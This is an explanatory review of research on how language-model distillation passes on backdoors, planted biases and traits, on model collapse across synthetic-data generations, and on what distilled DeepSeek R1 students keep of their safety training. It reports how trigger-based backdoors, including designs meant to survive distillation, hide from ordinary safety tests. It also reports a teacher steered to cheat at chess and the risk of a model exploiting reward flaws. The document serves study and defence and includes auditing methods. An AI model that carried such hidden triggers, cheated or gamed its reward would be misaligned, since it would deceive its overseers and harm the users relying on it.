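The teachers refused 99 to 100 per cent of prompts containing the trigger that transferred best to students. Students trained by sequence distillation refused about 1 per cent of these prompts, much like the original models. Students trained by logit distillation on ordinary questions refused 57.5 per cent on average and up to 85.5 per cent, but their average across all four triggers in the study was 31.0 per cent. Most of the results come from a single training run.

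On average, knowledge of the tests passed to the students through all four channels, although a few Gemma students' scores fell slightly. The GPQA teachers had trained on the test questions themselves and the ARC teachers on a separate set of practice questions, but the students saw neither set.

Some of the improvement came from distillation in general. The smallest Qwen student's GPQA score rose by 3.5 points when it learned from number lists from a GPQA-trained teacher, but it also rose by 2.0 points when the teacher had never trained on GPQA. The difference is three answers on a 198-question test. The evidence from ARC is stronger, because number lists from a teacher that had not trained on ARC lowered the same student's score by 2.6 points, while lists from the ARC-trained teacher raised it by 6.3.

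This student was a different size from its teacher, and number lists did not pass a preference for cats between Qwen models of different sizes. One possible reason for the difference in results is that the teachers had been trained to answer with a single letter, in the same format as the test. The students may have learned some of that general skill as well as knowledge of science, and the study does not separate the two.

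Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, ran a cleaner test of whether a skill can pass through unrelated text. They trained a Qwen teacher to count letters in phrases, then had it answer ordinary instructions, excluding any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. A student trained on the text of those answers improved from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent at letter counting. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6 per cent. A Nemotron student, from a different company, gained nothing from the teacher's answers. In this experiment, the skill passed through unrelated text only between models with a common base.

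### Why a conditional change leaves fewer traces

Training a model on a test shifts its probabilities slightly on many kinds of prompt. Backdoor training aims to change the model's behaviour on prompts with the trigger and leave the rest alone. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training prompts contains the trigger, and that a student starts from the same weights as the teacher had before its backdoor training. The average gap between the two models' outputs is then

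$$\bar D = p\,D_{\text{trigger}} + (1-p)\,D_{\text{clean}}$$

where each $D$ is the average KL divergence on one kind of prompt. For a backdoor, $D_{\text{trigger}}$ is large and $D_{\text{clean}}$ is close to zero. If no training prompt contains the trigger, $p$ is zero and only the small second term remains. A broad trait has no such dependence, because the teacher differs from the original model on most prompts.

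The small second term helps explain why probabilities matter so much. Suppose, as an invented example, that backdoor training raises the chance of a refusal on an ordinary prompt from 0.001 to 0.002. Among 3,000 written answers, a developer would expect six refusals instead of three, a difference that could easily be chance. A student that matches probabilities is trained on the 0.002 itself, on every prompt. Matching thousands of these slightly changed probabilities can move its weights in the direction that gave the teacher its backdoor, much as matching number answers moved the toy student towards cats.

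If this explanation is right, enough text should partly make up for the missing probabilities, and Dubiński and colleagues found that it does. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise, then had the teachers write lists of numbers. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5 per cent for the teachers, and on none of the prompts with a male name or no name. A student of a different teacher, trained on the text alone of 4.5 million lists, first answered in French after about 3.4 million lists, peaked at 17.0 per cent and ended at 8.5 per cent. The near-zero result for text in Mansurov and colleagues' study therefore applies to training on 3,000 examples, and a company distilling a commercial model may use far more.

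The same group tested a tendency that does not depend on a trigger. They steered a teacher to cheat in a chess environment, for example by overwriting the position on the board, and trained students on the number lists and probabilities it produced. The students tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. The models and training differed from those in the French experiment, so comparing the two experiments does not directly measure how much a trigger hinders transfer.

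A student trained on its teacher's output probabilities does not always inherit the teacher's backdoor. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) used logit distillation on a public set of ordinary instructions to train students from six teachers with backdoors taken from earlier research. When harmful requests included the trigger, the teachers gave harmful answers to 10 to 93 per cent of them, but the students did so for less than 6 per cent. With backdoors designed to survive distillation, the students' rate reached about 60 per cent.

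Some of these designed backdoors also passed between models from different companies. A Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher answered in French to 68.6 per cent of prompts with the trigger and 3.3 per cent without it. Inheriting a backdoor therefore does not always require a shared base model, as transfer through number lists seems to. A backdoor for harmful answers did not transfer between the same two models. Instead, the student became less safe in general, complying with 20.7 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger and 21.1 per cent without it.

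### When the training prompts contain the trigger

In *On-Policy Distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put the trigger in 2 per cent of the training prompts. Their teacher, a version of Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, answered harmful requests when the trigger was present and usually refused them otherwise. The student started as the same model without the backdoor.

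| Method | Harmful answers with the trigger (%) | Harmful answers without it (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | 89.2 | 15.8 | 73.3 |
| Sequence distillation | 56.7 | 6.7 | 50.0 |
| Logit distillation | 61.7 | 8.3 | 53.3 |
| Logit distillation with reverse KL | 53.3 | 16.7 | 36.7 |

Sequence distillation passed on the backdoor 56.7 per cent of the time in this study, compared with about 1 per cent in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment. The main reason is that this study's teacher received prompts containing the trigger and wrote harmful answers to them. The student's training text therefore paired the trigger with the harmful behaviour, and the student could learn the connection by ordinary imitation. The two studies also used different models and behaviours, so the trigger's presence may not explain the whole difference.

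In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers, so it never trains on a harmful answer from the teacher, yet this method passed on the backdoor most strongly. To test whether the student was reinforcing its own harmful answers, Fu and colleagues discarded those answers before each update, but the backdoor still passed to the student. They then averaged the teacher's probabilities across each pair of matching prompts, one with the trigger and one without, so that the student received the same guidance on both. The gap between the student's behavior with and without the trigger almost disappeared. The student therefore acquires the backdoor from the difference between the teacher's probabilities on the two prompts. The table suggests that on-policy distillation is stronger because the student trains on its own text, since neither the probabilities nor the reverse KL loss had the same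 effect with fixed text. The on-policy results varied considerably between runs, particularly without the trigger.

A developer might use on-policy distillation to make a student safer. Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied this case with teachers that refused harmful requests more reliably than the students did, except when a trigger was present. When a Qwen2.5 model with three billion weights served as both teacher and student, and about 3 per cent of prompts contained the trigger, the trained student answered about 67 per cent of harmful requests with the trigger. Without the trigger it answered fewer than 5 per cent, which was better than before training, so an ordinary safety test would have shown only an improvement.

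Smaller students needed more exposure to the trigger. When the same teacher trained a student half its size, the backdoor rate was close to zero with the trigger in 3 per cent of prompts and reached 98 per cent with the trigger in 10 per cent. Longer training could make up for having few trigger prompts. With only ten, the student the same size as the teacher had a backdoor rate of almost zero after eight passes through the data and 67 per cent after sixteen.

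Luo and colleagues attribute this delay to how the student gets feedback. At each position, their method directly corrects only the sixteen tokens that the student rates most likely. At first, few of the tokens the backdoored teacher favoured were among them. This resembles the "goblin" example, in which the largest correction applied to a token that the student rarely wrote. As the two models' likely tokens began to overlap, the backdoor rate rose. Limiting the size of each correction slowed the process, but Song and Zheng note that it did not reliably prevent the backdoor as training continued.

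Song and Zheng also point out that this attack combines a compromised teacher with prompts that contain the trigger. The attack is not evidence that a backdoor forms on its own when the teacher and data are clean. An attacker could create both conditions by, for example, publishing a model along with a dataset for distilling it.

### Whether the teacher or the data supplied the backdoor

A student that refuses when it sees a trigger may have the teacher's backdoor, or it may refuse whenever a prompt contains something odd. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, separate these possibilities with a measure called selectivity. They trained teachers to give a fixed refusal when a prompt contained a rare string of letters, then tested teachers and students with that string and with six other rare strings of the same length:

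$$S = A - \frac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j$$

Here $A$ is the share of prompts the model refuses when they contain the real trigger, and $C_j$ is the share it refuses when they contain control string $j$ instead. Selectivity is 1 if only the real trigger works, and 0 if the control strings work equally well.

In one set of runs, Qwen teachers refused 96% of prompts with the trigger and 51% of those with a control string, a difference (selectivity) of 45 percentage points. Their students refused 16% and 19%, a selectivity of −3 points. The students also refused 12% of unaltered prompts, compared with 2% for the teachers. They had become somewhat more likely to refuse in general, but had no working backdoor. A developer who measured only the rise in refusals on prompts with the trigger could have mistaken this general change for a weak backdoor.

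The researchers then trained more students on the same 3,000 prompts without a teacher. These students learned from human-written answers to the 2,850 ordinary prompts and from the fixed refusal to the 150 prompts with the trigger. The table compares their selectivity with that of the teachers and the distilled students, averaged over three runs.

| Model family and position of the trigger | Teacher | Distilled student | Student without a teacher |
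|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, varied | 0.450 | −0.026 | −0.012 |
| Qwen, always at the end | 0.005 | 0.513 | 0.013 |
| Llama, varied | 0.612 | 0.190 | 0.030 |
| Llama, always at the end | 0.294 | 0.910 | 0.886 |
| Gemma, varied | 0.858 | 0.537 | 0.098 |
| Gemma, always at the end | 0.866 | 0.805 | 0.771 |

When the trigger always came at the end, Llama and Gemma students learned almost the same backdoor with or without a teacher. The 150 examples were enough to teach it, so blaming the teacher would have been a mistake. The Llama students were much more selective than their teachers, which often refused on the control strings too. When the trigger's position varied, the Llama and Gemma students learned much more of the backdoor with a teacher than without one.

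The Qwen student, the smallest of the three, needed a teacher even when the trigger stayed at the end. Training on the teacher's text without its probabilities gave a selectivity of 0.398, about three quarters of the improvement that distillation gave over training without a teacher. The training sets with and without the teacher's text contained the same refusals to the 150 trigger prompts, so the difference must come from the other 2,850 answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student fits text from a related model more easily than text from people, which leaves more capacity for the few unusual examples, but they did not test this directly.

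When Sumit and colleagues removed the 150 prompts, selectivity fell to within 0.004 of zero for every family. This supports the explanation for the high sequence-distillation rate in Fu and colleagues' study. But Sumit and colleagues tested only one simple trigger, on students with about one billion weights or fewer. De Muri and colleagues found that a backdoor designed to survive distillation can pass to a student without any such prompts.

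Poisoned data can also give a student a backdoor when its teacher has none. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation* (Ma, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with image classifiers. When a tenth of one class's training images were poisoned, the student put about 75 per cent of that class's test images in the attacker's chosen category if they carried the trigger. Its accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. The study did not cover language models, but the results from the Llama and Gemma students trained without a teacher lead to the same practical conclusion, that checking the teacher does not make the training data safe.

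### Injected bias on unfamiliar tasks

An attacker can also plant a bias that needs no trigger. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) trained teachers on 10,000 examples, 50 of which promoted a fictitious company called Gibble. A student then learned from a teacher's answers on ten tasks. On those tasks, one teacher, a version of Google's Gemma2-9B, promoted Gibble in 69.2 per cent of its answers, and its student, a smaller Gemma model, in 73.6 per cent.

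The difference was much larger on tasks that neither model had trained on. The teacher promoted Gibble in 5.6 per cent of answers and the student in 33.4 per cent, about six times as often. With a Qwen2-14B teacher and a Gemma2-2B student, the rates were 1.6 and 46.8 per cent, a ratio of 29. These two models come from different companies, so the bias did not depend on a shared base model. The ratios are high partly because the teachers rarely promoted Gibble on these tasks.

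Much of the increase probably came from the student training on more biased text than the teacher did. The teacher trained on 50 promotional answers, or 0.5 per cent of its data. If it then promoted Gibble in about 69 per cent of the 5,000 answers it wrote for the student, the student trained on nearly 3,500 promotional answers.

Chaudhari and colleagues also tested a narrower bias, which promoted the company only in summaries of product reviews. The promotion rate rose from 69.4 per cent in the teacher to 76.9 per cent in the student, with no promotion on other tasks. The bias clearly transferred, but results across three runs varied by about as much as this increase, so the increase is weak evidence that distillation strengthened the bias.

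Unlike the traits in subliminal learning, this bias was visible in the student's training data. A person who looked through it would have found the same unknown company in most of the answers. Automated filters missed the poisoned examples in the teacher's data because each one read like a normal answer with a recommendation at the end. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest setting rules for each task, such as a ban on recommending other products in a review summary, and having a model flag answers that break them.

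### Testing the student

These experiments do not settle whether anyone has a duty to look for such traits. A developer who does look will learn little from the usual tests. In Luo and colleagues' study, the student models did better on ordinary harmful requests even though they had a backdoor. Chaudhari and colleagues' biased models scored about as well as clean ones on a standard test of knowledge.

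Sumit and colleagues recommend testing teacher and student on the same prompts with the suspected trigger, with control strings, and with neither. The auditor should also try the trigger in more than one position. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused 44 to 89 per cent of prompts with the trigger in the middle. Their students refused 85 to 88 per cent of prompts with the trigger at the end, but only 10 to 14 per cent with it in the middle. An auditor who tested the trigger only in the middle would have concluded that distillation had almost removed the backdoor.

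The scoring has to allow for changes in wording. In Mansurov and colleagues' study, no student ever reproduced the teacher's refusal sentence exactly, so searching for that sentence gave a backdoor rate of zero even for the student that refused 85.5 per cent of the time. Some refusals also included plausible excuses. When a request for the best countries to visit contained a number as its trigger, one student replied that the number looked like a mistaken year. A reader of the log could easily take that for a sensible response to a typing error.

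To find out whether a backdoor came from the teacher or the data, the developer needs to train a second student on the same prompts without the suspect teacher. If the data is the source, replacing the teacher and training again could produce the same backdoor. The tests should include tasks outside the student's training data, where Chaudhari and colleagues found the largest increase in bias. They should also cover the finished model, since Luo and colleagues' student seemed free of backdoors halfway through training.

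All the tests for a backdoor need a suspected trigger, and auditors often do not have one. Fu and colleagues propose a training-time defence that works without one. It replaces uncommon words in each prompt with synonyms and compares the teacher's probabilities for the two versions. Where they differ by more than a set amount, the student learns from the probabilities for the reworded prompt. This reduced the share of harmful answers to prompts with the trigger from 89.2 to 15.0 per cent. The method assumes that the trigger is an uncommon word. It also needs the teacher's probabilities, which a company that collects text through a competitor's paid service usually does not have.

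## Generations of models trained on their predecessors' text

Model collapse, unlike backdoors and injected biases, can develop without anyone tampering with a teacher model or its data. It can happen even if every model in the series reproduces the patterns in its training data reasonably well. Whether anyone has a duty to prevent this change in the models is a separate question.

### The 2024 experiments

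The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in July 2024. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta language model with 125 million weights, on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had this model, generation 0, predict the 64 tokens after each block, which produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original. They trained generation 1 on that dataset, had generation 1 write the data for generation 2, and continued to generation 9. They ran the whole series five times.

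The researchers measured performance by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy loss. A perplexity of 20 means a model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity on real articles rose from 20 to 28. When they mixed a random 10 per cent of the original text into each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly. Those models also made ten passes through the data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original text.

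The samples got worse in a way that an average score does not show. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a muddled account of Revival architecture. Generation 5 wrote a list of languages, and generation 9 wrote about jackrabbits with tails of various colours. Penalising repeated phrases made the results worse, doubling the perplexity. Later models wrote more of the sequences that the first model rated as likely, along with some it would never have written.

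Shumailov and colleagues distinguish two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and often has much less variety. They point out that rare cases often concern marginalised groups, so early collapse could make a model less fair while its average performance still looks good.

### Why rare cases disappear first

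Suppose one text in 10,000 uses a particular dialect, and a model that has learned this share exactly writes 10,000 texts as training data for its successor. The chance that none of them uses the dialect is $(1-1/10{,}000)^{10{,}000}$, or about 37 per cent. If that happens, neither the successor nor any later generation can recover the dialect without outside data.

The same loss occurs with a continuous quantity. Take a Gaussian, or bell curve, with variance $\sigma_0^2$. Draw $M$ samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, draw $M$ samples from that, and repeat. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average a little too small:

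$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\sigma_{n+1}^2 \mid \sigma_n^2\right]=\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)\sigma_n^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\!\left[\sigma_n^2\right]=\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\sigma_0^2$$

With 100 samples per generation, the expected variance falls by 1 per cent each time, leaving about 37 per cent after 100 generations. If the mean has not moved, values at least three original standard deviations from it have fallen from one draw in 370 to about one in 1.4 million. Values within one original standard deviation have risen from 68 to 90 per cent of draws.

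Even when the estimate is corrected for bias, the variance in any single series shrinks to zero with probability one. Shumailov and colleagues prove their theorem for this unbiased version, which divides by $M-1$ and keeps the expected variance constant. The variance shrinks because the random errors multiply, so a fall of 10 per cent followed by a rise of 10 per cent leaves 99 per cent of the original value. The average across many series stays level only because the variance becomes very large in a few of them.

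How fast the variance shrinks depends heavily on the sample size. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, a hundred generations would remove only about 0.01 per cent of the expected variance. Real models, however, have other sources of error that large datasets do not remove. A network may be unable to represent the data exactly, and its training procedure may not find the best fit it could represent.

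### Replacing human data or adding to it

Critics of these experiments reply that real projects add synthetic data to human data rather than replacing the human data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches by training language models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. At each generation, the newest model generated a dataset the same size as the original. The next model then trained either on only those new stories (replacement) or on the original stories and all the stories generated so far (accumulation).

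Test loss increased over the generations under replacement and stayed level or fell under accumulation, for every model size and sampling setting. Because accumulation also gives later models more data, the researchers ran another series with a dataset that grew at the same rate but was entirely synthetic. Those models still got worse, though more slowly than under replacement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, the initial dataset, so the experiment measures drift from that dataset rather than from human writing.

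The researchers explain the difference with linear regression. Each model fits $d$ coefficients to $T$ examples per generation, and each new batch of labels contains fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Under replacement, earlier work had shown that the test error of the $n$th model is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulation it is

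$$E_{\text{accumulate}}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

Under replacement, each model inherits all the earlier noise at full strength and adds its own. Under accumulation, the $i$th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise moves the fitted coefficients $1/i$ as much as under replacement and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's.

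| Model in the series | Replacement | Growing dataset, all synthetic | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10th | 10.00 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100th | 100.00 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

Accumulation can increase error even when it keeps the error bounded. In the regression example, it eventually adds up to 64 per cent to the error of a model trained on the real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) makes the same criticism more generally. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, they also found a milder form of collapse under accumulation. Error still rose slowly, and the generated faces kept broad differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses and accessories.

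The guarantee also depends on assumptions about the models. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation can prevent collapse under standard statistical conditions, even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided that sample sizes grow modestly with the number of generations. It also gives examples, which it describes as artificial, where those conditions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily quickly despite accumulation.

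Accumulation is nevertheless closer to current practice than replacement. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, note that nobody deletes the web after training a model, and that Meta's training sets grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They also calculate that in the simplest sampling model, the number of generations before total collapse is proportional to the dataset's size times its entropy, a measure of variety. At web scale, that would allow trillions of successive models. They expect some rare cases to disappear much earlier, but say nobody knows how many or how fast. Two of the four authors also worked on the accumulation study, so the paper is not an independent check on it.

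### Disagreements over definitions and small synthetic shares

Part of the dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any increase in error compared with training on real data, while others require the error to grow without limit. Still others look for lost variety or for invented material that the original data would never contain. In one study of generated faces, error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original team called this collapse because error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse, since error had stopped rising.

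Even the original theorem mixes two effects. The fitted Gaussian's tails vanish, and its average distance from the true Gaussian keeps growing. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the distance grows because the mean wanders at random, not because the tails vanish. A developer trying to prevent one effect could therefore be measuring the other. In December 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* still described the field as lacking a general definition.

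A second disagreement is about how much synthetic data is too much. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that as little as 1 per cent can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In their regression analysis, as the dataset grows, the extra error due to synthetic data approaches

$$\zeta \approx p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

where $p$ is the synthetic share and $\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$ measures how far the rule behind the synthetic labels departs from the real one. Collecting more data of the same mixture cannot bring the error below this floor. But the share is squared, so the floor for a dataset with 1 per cent synthetic data is a ten-thousandth of the floor for an entirely synthetic one. At 30 per cent it is 9 per cent. The finding is that improvement eventually stops, which is a much weaker claim than that 1 per cent of synthetic text ruins a model.

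This result is compatible with the one on accumulation. Dohmatob and colleagues hold the gap between synthetic and real data fixed while the dataset grows. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, a larger dataset also makes each model more accurate, so its synthetic labels get closer to the truth. The better assumption for a language model probably depends on whether its errors come from too little data or from persistent biases, such as overuse of stock phrases.

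Larger experiments suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters as well as the amount. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion weights on as many as 200 billion tokens. With larger datasets, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained on a mixture containing two-thirds textbook-style text, which a model had written from keywords, did worse than those trained on plain web text, and using only the textbook-style text was notably worse. The study covers a single round of training, so its results don't rule out damage that builds up over generations.

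In August 2026, Xie and Hu reviewed this research in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*. They define collapse broadly, as a decline in performance when more and more synthetic data enters training, and set no threshold for the size of the decline. They repeat the finding that even a small share of synthetic data can cause collapse, but also describe mixtures as safe if that share stays below a limit that depends on the task. They do not reconcile these two claims. They recommend that developers keep some human data in every round and add synthetic data to it.

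Xie and Hu also suggest limiting synthetic data to 60 to 90 per cent for low-risk creative work, 30 to 50 per cent for models that follow instructions, and 10 per cent or less for medical, legal or financial reasoning. They cite no experiments for these figures, so the figures would be a poor basis for a legal standard. A more recent summary, in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026), lists the quality of the first model, the proportion of real data kept and the growth of the training set as the conditions that matter, but gives no single safe percentage.

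### Bias that grows over generations

Training on synthetic data can also strengthen a bias that nobody introduced deliberately. Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that how much the bias grows depends closely on whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Suppose 60 per cent of the biographies of surgeons in a dataset describe men. A model that draws its text at random from accurate probabilities will write about men roughly 60 per cent of the time, and its successor will learn about the same figure, but a model that always chooses the likelier option will write only about men. Settings that favour probable text fall in between. Shumailov and colleagues used one such setting, a search for the most probable continuation, which may have sped up the loss of rare cases.

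Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran the most detailed recent test on language models in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies covering 28 professions equally. They then had the model generate synthetic biographies, trained it on them, and repeated the process for five rounds. In one version, the model completed real biographies from their first 30 tokens, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three human-written examples.

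After each round, the researchers asked the model to pick the right profession for real biographies. They calculated a gender gap by combining the differences between its success rates for men and women across the professions, with zero meaning no difference. They also tracked the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 per cent.

| Round | Gender gap, completed biographies | MMLU (%) | Gender gap, new biographies | MMLU (%) |
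|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human data) | 13.18 | 42.14 | 13.18 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 41.97 | 16.36 | 40.55 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 39.54 | 18.82 | 38.80 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 35.54 | 15.64 | 29.23 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 33.82 | 13.93 | 26.85 |
| 5 | 19.38 | 32.08 | 13.45 | 24.63 |

With completed biographies, the gap grew by almost half. The model became relatively better at recognising nurses who were women and professors who were men, so training strengthened associations already in the data. In a control trained repeatedly on the human biographies, the gap stayed between about 11 and 13. Starting each round from a fresh copy of the model slowed the growth, but the gap still reached 17.92 by the fifth round.

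Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal any damage. The first round supports this, since the gap widened in both versions while MMLU scores fell by less than two points. The later rounds do not support it, because general knowledge had also declined substantially by then. Perplexity improved from 16.07 to 10.55 in the version with completed biographies, but the researchers calculated it on each round's own training text. Synthetic text is usually easier to predict, so this improvement is little evidence of whether the model itself got better or worse.

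With new biographies, the gap returned almost to its starting point, but by then the model scored no better than guessing on MMLU and identified fewer professions correctly. A model that fails more often for everyone can look fairer on this measure. Two other measures of bias moved in opposite directions in the version with completed biographies. A score for gender stereotypes doubled from 0.509 to 1.020, while the share of stereotyped sentences the model preferred on another test fell slightly, from 57.8 to 55.6 per cent. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and larger models may behave differently.

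Preventing collapse may not prevent political bias from growing. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, found that GPT-2 became increasingly right-leaning over rounds of training on its own continuations. The bias kept growing even with methods that reduced collapse, including accumulation, and it seemed to involve different neurons from collapse. The first version of the paper reported that two of these methods reduced both collapse and bias, so this finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

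Bias does not necessarily keep growing over generations. *Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* (2025) describes three generations of synthetic instructions from Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, in which gender bias appeared to move towards a similar level whatever its starting point. If so, repeated training could reduce the bias in a biased dataset but could also make a balanced dataset biased. Three generations are too few to show where the process would end. However, *Fairness Feedback Loops* (Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot, 2024) reports that models lost accuracy, fairness and representation of minority groups over generations, even when the first dataset was unbiased.

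### Why a duty is hard to assign

Collapse can occur even when no teacher is faulty, whereas in subliminal learning the teacher has a trait that an investigator could in principle find. Each model in the Gaussian example fits its data as well as the method allows, and the damage comes from repeating the process. The loss also doesn't depend on a hidden signal that only related models can pick up. A student from any model family will fail to learn a dialect that is missing from its training data.

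This makes it difficult to hold one developer responsible. Suppose a different company carried out each of the 100 refits. About 36.6 per cent of the original variance would be left at the end, or 37.0 per cent if any one company had stayed out. A court asking whether the harm would have happened without a particular company's conduct would find that each company made almost no difference, although together they removed most of the variance.

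Whether a model collapses may depend on more than its own developer's choices. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. In a wide range of cases, a model collapses if it trains, directly or through other models, on the outputs of a model that receives nothing from a stable source. One developer could therefore train entirely on synthetic text without collapse because its teacher learned from stable data, while another developer's model collapses because of a model several links away. A rule that counted only the synthetic share of a developer's dataset would be stricter on the developer whose model did not collapse.

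Developers may also be unable to measure that share. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic text in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse provide no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies creating and deploying language models share information about where text came from. This would divide the work between those who publish synthetic text and those who train on it, but it would do little about unlabelled pages already on the web.

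A duty to retain human data would be easier to assign, because each developer controls what data it keeps, but it would also favour established companies. Shumailov and colleagues describe a first-mover advantage for those who collected web text before language models were in wide use, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that the leading laboratories already have such collections. A newcomer would have to buy comparable data or try to separate human from synthetic text in a recent web crawl.

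A lawmaker could instead require whoever releases a model to test it on rare cases and minority groups and compare the results with its predecessor's. This duty would apply even if nobody had traced the cause of a decline. The tester would still have to decide in advance which groups to examine, and Proskurina and colleagues found that the choice of measure can determine whether a decline appears. Rules requiring developers to disclose synthetic training data would help outsiders interpret the test, but only for data the developers know to be synthetic.

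## What distilled reasoning models keep of their safety training

The most useful safety property a student could inherit from its teacher is the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The best public evidence on whether students inherit it comes from those trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. DeepSeek released these students openly, so outside researchers could test them. Given the results, a company that releases a student cannot assume that the teacher's safety tests apply to it, although the results do not themselves create any duties.

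### How DeepSeek trained the teacher and the students

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on the model, describes the teacher's safety training. DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and alternated supervised training with reinforcement learning. For the last stage, it collected 106,000 prompts with model-written responses labelled safe or unsafe, and trained a reward model to tell them apart. The reward model judged the whole response, including the reasoning. DeepSeek used its preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because with longer use the model being trained could learn to exploit flaws in the reward.

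The students had much simpler training. DeepSeek made two of them by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 samples from R1, according to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025). This sequence distillation used no reinforcement learning, and Yamaguchi and colleagues found no documented safety training for the students. Both started as base models, not the "instruct" versions that Meta and Alibaba had trained to hold conversations and refuse harmful requests.

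The distilled models may have learned from an unfinished version of R1. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, places a dataset of roughly 800,000 samples before R1's final training stage. If DeepSeek reused that dataset for the distilled models, as the matching size suggests, its reasoning samples came from a version of R1 that had not yet been trained on the safety reward. The dataset could still have contained some refusals, since its non-reasoning part drew on fine-tuning data from the earlier DeepSeek-V3.

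The chain may also go back further than R1. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek says that web pages in V3's pre-training data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but that it did not include them deliberately. This bears on allegations that Chinese laboratories copied US models.

### How the students differ from ordinary chat models

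*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, June 2026) compares four R1 students with Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 instruct models of the same sizes. It treats the instruct models as the students' starting points, but the 7B and 8B students did not start from them. For these two, the comparison shows how a student differs from a chat model that a customer might choose instead, but not what distillation removed.

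To test for stereotyping, the researchers asked each model whether it agreed with statements such as "Rich people are smelly". With an ordinary system prompt, the students agreed with 10.50 per cent of stereotypes on average, compared with 4.91 per cent for the instruct models. The 4.91 per cent figure averages the comparison models for every training method in the study and counts the smallest one three times. The four comparison models that match the R1 students average 4.5 per cent.

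The prompt in the privacy test contained personal details, such as email addresses, and asked the model to repeat one. One version also included three examples of refusing such questions, and another included three examples of answering them. The table gives the instruct model's result first and the R1 student's second.

| Student | Agreement with stereotypes (%) | Toxicity score (%) | Leaks after examples of refusal (%) | Leaks after examples of disclosure (%) |
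|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 16.0 → 39.0 | 11.9 → 23.3 | 42.2 → 4.6 | 96.3 → 40.0 |
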